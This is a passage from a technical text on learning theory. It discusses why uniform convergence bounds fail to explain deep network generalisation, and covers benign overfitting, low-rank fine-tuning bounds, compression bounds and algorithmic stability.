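*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiments also rule out a more general explanation, that the networks training can reach form a simple class. If they did, training error would be close to risk whatever the labels. With random labels the risk is 0.9, so the training error would have to be near 0.9, but it is zero. Any valid bound on the gap between risk and training error that ignores the labels must therefore be at least 0.9 for the small Inception network, although its actual gap with true labels is 0.14.

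### Vacuous bounds and bad classifiers

A bound above 1 does not show that a classifier is bad. The small Inception network has the same vacuous bound whether it is trained on true or random labels, but its test error is 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. With 10,000 held-out test images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk of the network trained on true labels by 0.155 with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used those images to choose the network.

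If the labels of fresh images are also random, every classifier has a risk of 0.9, so the random-label network has zero excess risk despite its large generalisation gap. The same was true in the earlier coin-flip contest.

Still, the excess risk can be large when the bound is vacuous. The earlier example with 2n equally likely inputs and coin-flip targets shows this for the 0–1 loss too. If H can label the inputs in every way, L* is 0, but a sample of n examples leaves about 61% of the inputs unseen, so no learner's expected risk can be below about 0.30. No theorem that covers every distribution can therefore guarantee a small excess risk for such a class. A useful guarantee has to use other information, such as how the learner chooses among the predictors that fit or how the data are distributed.

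### Counting only what the learner outputs

The obvious repair is to leave out predictors that the learner never selects. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, apply this to *uniform convergence*, the method of bounding the gap between risk and training error for all predictors in a class at once. They discard a fraction δ of all possible samples, keep only the predictors that the learner outputs on the rest, and take the largest gap over the remaining predictors and samples. No two-sided uniform bound for that learner can be smaller than this gap.

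They then construct a problem where even this bound is close to 1. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has two parts:

- The signal is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n in a few dimensions.
- The noise is a Gaussian vector in D dimensions, independent of the label, with variance 32/D in each coordinate. Its squared length is about 32.

The learner is a linear classifier that starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example. Its final signal weights are 2n·u, and its final noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

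Suppose n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, and define the score as the label times the classifier's output, so that a negative score is a mistake. On a fresh example, the signal adds exactly 4 to the score. The noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about 1, because a fresh noise vector is nearly orthogonal to all the training noise vectors. The risk is therefore about 1 in 25,000. On a training example, the weights already include that example's noise vector, which adds another 32, so the score is about 36 and the training error is zero.

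Suppose we reverse the noise vector of every training example but keep the signals and labels. The copy of the noise in the weights now subtracts 32, so the scores fall to about −28 and the classifier misclassifies all 10,000 examples. The reversed sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. If we discard 5% of all samples, then for at least 90% of samples we keep both the sample and its reversal. For each of these samples, the class of classifiers trained on the samples we kept contains one that has almost no risk but misclassifies every example in that sample.

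This failure is one-sided. The training error on the reversed sample is far above the risk, whereas the excess-risk proof needs to control G, the amount by which a risk exceeds its training error. G is tiny over the pruned class, because every predictor in it has a risk near zero. But the random signs used in symmetrisation make 2·Rad_n bound deviations in both directions, so here it must be at least about 0.9. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but that they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. A bound that starts from the low risk of all the outputs would be circular, because low risk is what it was supposed to prove.

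The example is artificial in that the problem changes with n. For a fixed D, the VC dimension is finite, so the ordinary bound would become useful with enough data. But Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with the number of input dimensions fixed at 1,000. The two categories were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the network's test error fell like 1/√n. Yet when Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

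All of this is consistent with the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class to be learnable under every distribution and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

### The reply through surrogates

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learner's own outputs may form too rich a class. They compare ĥ with a *surrogate* q, a second predictor that depends on the same data but belongs to a simpler class, and write

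E[L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] = E[L(ĥ) − L(q)] + E[L(q) − L̂(q)] + E[L̂(q) − L̂(ĥ)].

We need uniform convergence only for the middle term. In the linear example, let q be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. The middle term is then easy to bound because q has only a few nonzero weights. The last term is zero because both classifiers fit the sample perfectly. The calculation with Gaussian vectors shows that the first term is about 1 in 25,000.

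The difficulty now lies in that calculation. Uniform convergence explains why the simple classifier works, and a separate argument, specific to this distribution, explains why the extra weights do no harm. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered the trimmed classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain the original. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as splitting the explanation in two, with uniform convergence supplying only one part, which seems a fair account of how the dispute was left. They also give a general way to construct surrogates by retraining the learner on partly re-randomised data. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information in this way is enough to restore uniform convergence.

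### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Linear regression with more features than examples shows the same division, and its theory is nearly complete. Many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the shortest of them. *Benign overfitting* means that this predictor has low excess risk even though it fits the noise.

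Suppose ten strong features of variance 1 determine the target, up to noise of variance σ², and D = 10 million weak features, each of variance 0.00001, are unrelated to it. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost orthogonal. To fit the noise ξ in one training target, the solution adds ξ/100 times the weak part of that input to the weights. This changes the prediction by ξ on that example and hardly at all on others. With n = 10,000 training examples, these changes together add a variance of only (n/D)σ² = 0.001σ² to the prediction on a fresh input.

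The strong features behave as in ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, even though the fit has no explicit penalty. Estimating their weights adds about another 10/n = 0.001 times σ² to the excess risk. The implicit penalty also shrinks these weights by about 1%, which adds roughly 0.0001 times the squared length of the true weight vector.

In general, let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the variances of the features along their principal directions, and let k be the number of strong directions. The noise then contributes, up to constants,

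σ²·[k/n + n·(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)/(λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²].

Bartlett and colleagues quote a matching lower bound for Gaussian inputs. Overfitting is benign only if there are few strong directions and far more than n weak ones of comparable size. This condition is demanding: for the Laplace kernel in a fixed odd number of dimensions, for example, the excess risk of the exact fit stays above a positive constant for any kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data.

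Bartlett and colleagues also show why the usual uniform bounds are too loose when overfitting is benign. Many of these bounds, including the norm-based ones for neural networks, hold for any inputs, so they also apply when the test inputs are the training inputs and only the noise is new. A predictor that fits the training labels exactly then errs by the difference between the old and new noise, so its risk is 2σ² and its excess risk is σ². Any such bound must therefore be at least σ² at every sample size, whereas the excess risk on fresh inputs in the example above is about 0.002σ², ignoring the small bias. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that an explanation of benign overfitting has to use more information about how the data arise.

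Negrea and colleagues prove a companion result for Gaussian inputs: even if we discard almost a third of all possible training samples, no two-sided uniform bound on the learner's outputs can converge to 1.5σ² or less. Their surrogate is the exact fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, this surrogate does belong to a class with uniform convergence.

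### Limits on the weights

Limiting the size of the weights, instead of their number, gives a smaller class. Suppose the networks in H have one hidden layer of sigmoid units, with absolute output weights that sum to at most 1 and absolute weights into each hidden unit that sum to at most W. If the p inputs lie between −1 and 1, Rad_n(H) is at most W·√(2 ln(2p)/n), however many hidden units there are. For W = 10, 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, this bound is 0.16, and a margin of 0.5 gives a complexity term of 0.63.

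Bounds for deeper networks are even looser. If the squared weights in each of L layers sum to at most W², one bound is of order √L·W^L/√n. For five layers and the same 60,000 examples, ignoring constants, this is 0.3 for W = 2 and about 900 for W = 10.

The usefulness of such a bound depends on the norms that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter measured these for five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the norms grew so fast that two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch. In the linear example, the weight vector has length 6√n, which cancels the 1/√n in the norm bound and leaves a complexity term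 of about 1.9 at every sample size.

A solution with a smaller norm doesn't always have a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, and the solution had a norm of 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

### Interpolating predictors only

Another proposal is to consider only predictors with zero training error. For a rich class this is not enough by itself. One can train a network to fit both the correctly labelled training set and a second set of images with wrong labels, so the largest risk among these predictors is close to 1.

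Classical bounds can still be useful for such classes if the predictor's norm is limited. If there is no noise and some predictor of limited complexity has zero risk, the simplest predictor that fits the sample perfectly is at most as complex as that one. Bartlett and colleagues note that classical bounds then show that its risk converges to zero as the sample grows.

With noise, the bound must also use the input distribution. If the regression example has only its ten million weak features and the targets are pure noise, a weight vector w has excess risk 0.00001·|w|². The shortest perfect fit has a squared length of about 100σ², so its excess risk is about 0.001σ². Every perfect fit up to twice as long has an excess risk of at most about 0.004σ². This bound holds uniformly over predictors that have fitted pure noise, and it is close to their actual excess risk. Neither objection applies,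 because the bound is one-sided and uses the variances of the features, which a learner with real data would have to know or estimate.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model often uses a much smaller class than pretraining. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes a p × p weight matrix and adds to it the product of a p × r matrix and an r × p matrix. For p = 4,096 and r = 8, these two matrices have 65,536 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

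Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, bounds the excess risk of ERM over corrections of rank r. The assumptions are as follows:

- The loss is bounded and Lipschitz, and the inputs are bounded.
- The best correction has rank r* ≤ r and belongs to the class.
- Near the best correction, the excess risk lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance from it.

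The last assumption gives a Bernstein condition, and a local Rademacher argument then yields an excess risk of order r·p·ln(n)/n. The proof has a gap, because it requires every point on the line segment between a correction and the best one to stay in the class, but an average of two matrices of rank r can have rank 2r. For linear models, working with rank 2r should repair this, with a larger constant. The stated constant also needs correcting, because the calculation rounds 55,296 to 2^15, which is smaller (32,768), when it should round up.

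The lower bound uses linear regression on random matrices with Gaussian noise. It is of order r·p/n when the rank r of the class equals the rank r* of the target. Arunan J also states it for larger r, but the proof then uses targets of rank r, so it supports only r*·p/n for targets of rank r*. This agrees with another result in the same paper, in which a learner that penalises the sum of the singular values reaches r*·p/n, up to logarithms, even if r is too large. The two bounds have the same rate but cover different problems, because the squared loss in the lower-bound example is unbounded.

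The theorem is of little use as a numerical guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. For p = 4,096, r = 8 and 10,000 examples, r·p/n is already 3.3. With the corrected constant, and with all problem-dependent factors set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 40 billion examples.

Arunan J also fine-tuned two small language models on 500 examples per task. With RoBERTa on a sentiment task, validation loss was lowest at rank 32 (0.27) and rose to 0.64 at rank 128. That fits the prediction that too high a rank hurts ERM. But every rank used the same learning rate, and accuracy at rank 128 fell from 90% to 65%, so unstable training may partly explain the higher loss.

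### Compressed models

A model stored in c bits is one of at most 2^c models, so the bound for finite classes applies. With losses between 0 and B, the gap is at most

B·√((c·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Suppose there are n = 10 million independent documents, and the loss is the fraction of next words in a document that the model predicts wrongly. A billion weights at 16 bits each give a bound of about 24 on the gap. For the bound to fall below 0.1, the model must fit into about 36 kilobytes. A rank-8 correction to one matrix of size 4,096, at four bits per weight, takes 33 kilobytes and gives a bound of 0.095. The frozen part of the model adds nothing to the bound, as long as its training did not use these documents.

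The logarithmic loss, usually reported for language models, has an upper limit B if the model's predictions are mixed with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With a weight of one tenth on the uniform guess and 50,000 possible words, B is about 13, and the same correction gives a gap of 1.25. A compressed model with a training loss of 4 would then have a risk of at most 5.3. This bound is non-vacuous because it is below 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly, but it may still be far above the model's actual risk.

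The guarantee covers the compressed model, which may predict worse than the original. Nagarajan and Kolter make this point about earlier bounds for compressed networks and for networks with randomised weights. Extending such a bound to the original network requires an argument that the discarded details are harmless, as it does for Negrea and colleagues' surrogates.

### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds do not use the complexity of the class. A learner is *uniformly τ-stable* if replacing one training example never changes its loss on any example by more than τ.

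The expected gap of such a learner is at most τ. Swapping a training example z_i with a fresh example z does not change any probabilities, so the expected loss on z_i after training with z_i equals the expected loss on z after training with z in place of z_i. The expected gap is therefore an average of differences between the losses on z of two predictors whose training samples differ in one example. For ERM, the expected excess risk is at most the expected gap, so it is also at most τ.

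Curvature is one source of stability. Suppose the loss is K-Lipschitz in the weights and *μ-strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as μ/2 times the squared distance. Replacing one example then moves the empirical minimiser by at most 2K/(μn), so τ is at most 2K²/(μn). For K = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound on τ is 0.002, regardless of the number of weights.

High-probability bounds took longer to reach this scale. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) traces the earlier progress and proves a bound that reaches it. The table gives the stability term of each bound, without constants, for τ = 0.002, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Each bound also has a sampling term of order B·√(ln(1/δ)/n), which is 0.017 for B = 1.

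| Result | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | τ·√(n·ln(1/δ)) | 0.35 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | τ·ln(n)·ln(1/δ) | 0.055 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | τ·ln(1/δ) | 0.006 |

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that the last form is the best possible in the worst case, up to constants. For empirical minimisers they prove faster rates on the excess risk itself:

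- If the loss is K-Lipschitz and μ-strongly convex, the excess risk is at most a constant times K²·ln(1/δ)/(μn). Earlier results had an extra factor of ln n or needed a smoothness assumption.
- Strong convexity can give way to a weaker condition, that the empirical risk grows at least quadratically with distance from the set of its minimisers. There may then be many minimisers, and the one the learner picks need not be stable.
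- If ERM is uniformly τ-stable and the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and constant C, the excess risk is of order (τ + (B + C)/n)·ln(1/δ).
- For smooth losses, the rate can improve to 1/n² when there is little noise. This requires the squared slope of the empirical risk to be at least a fixed multiple of its height above the minimum, a property known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

Approximate minimisation adds more to the bound here than to the three-term bound. In the strongly convex case, an empirical risk ε above the minimum adds up to K·√(2ε/μ), which is 0.045 for ε = 0.0001 in the example, whereas it adds only ε to the three-term bound.

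These theorems give no useful bound for the networks in the random-label experiments. The gap there was 0.9, so τ must be at least 0.9. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, as Zhang and colleagues observe, so the same learner has the same τ when the labels are true. Bartlett and colleagues also consider that stability does not seem to apply to predictors that interpolate. The result under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition does not assume stability, but it covers every empirical minimiser, so if a network can fit the training set perfectly and still misclassify most new images, either the theorem's conditions fail or its bound is large.
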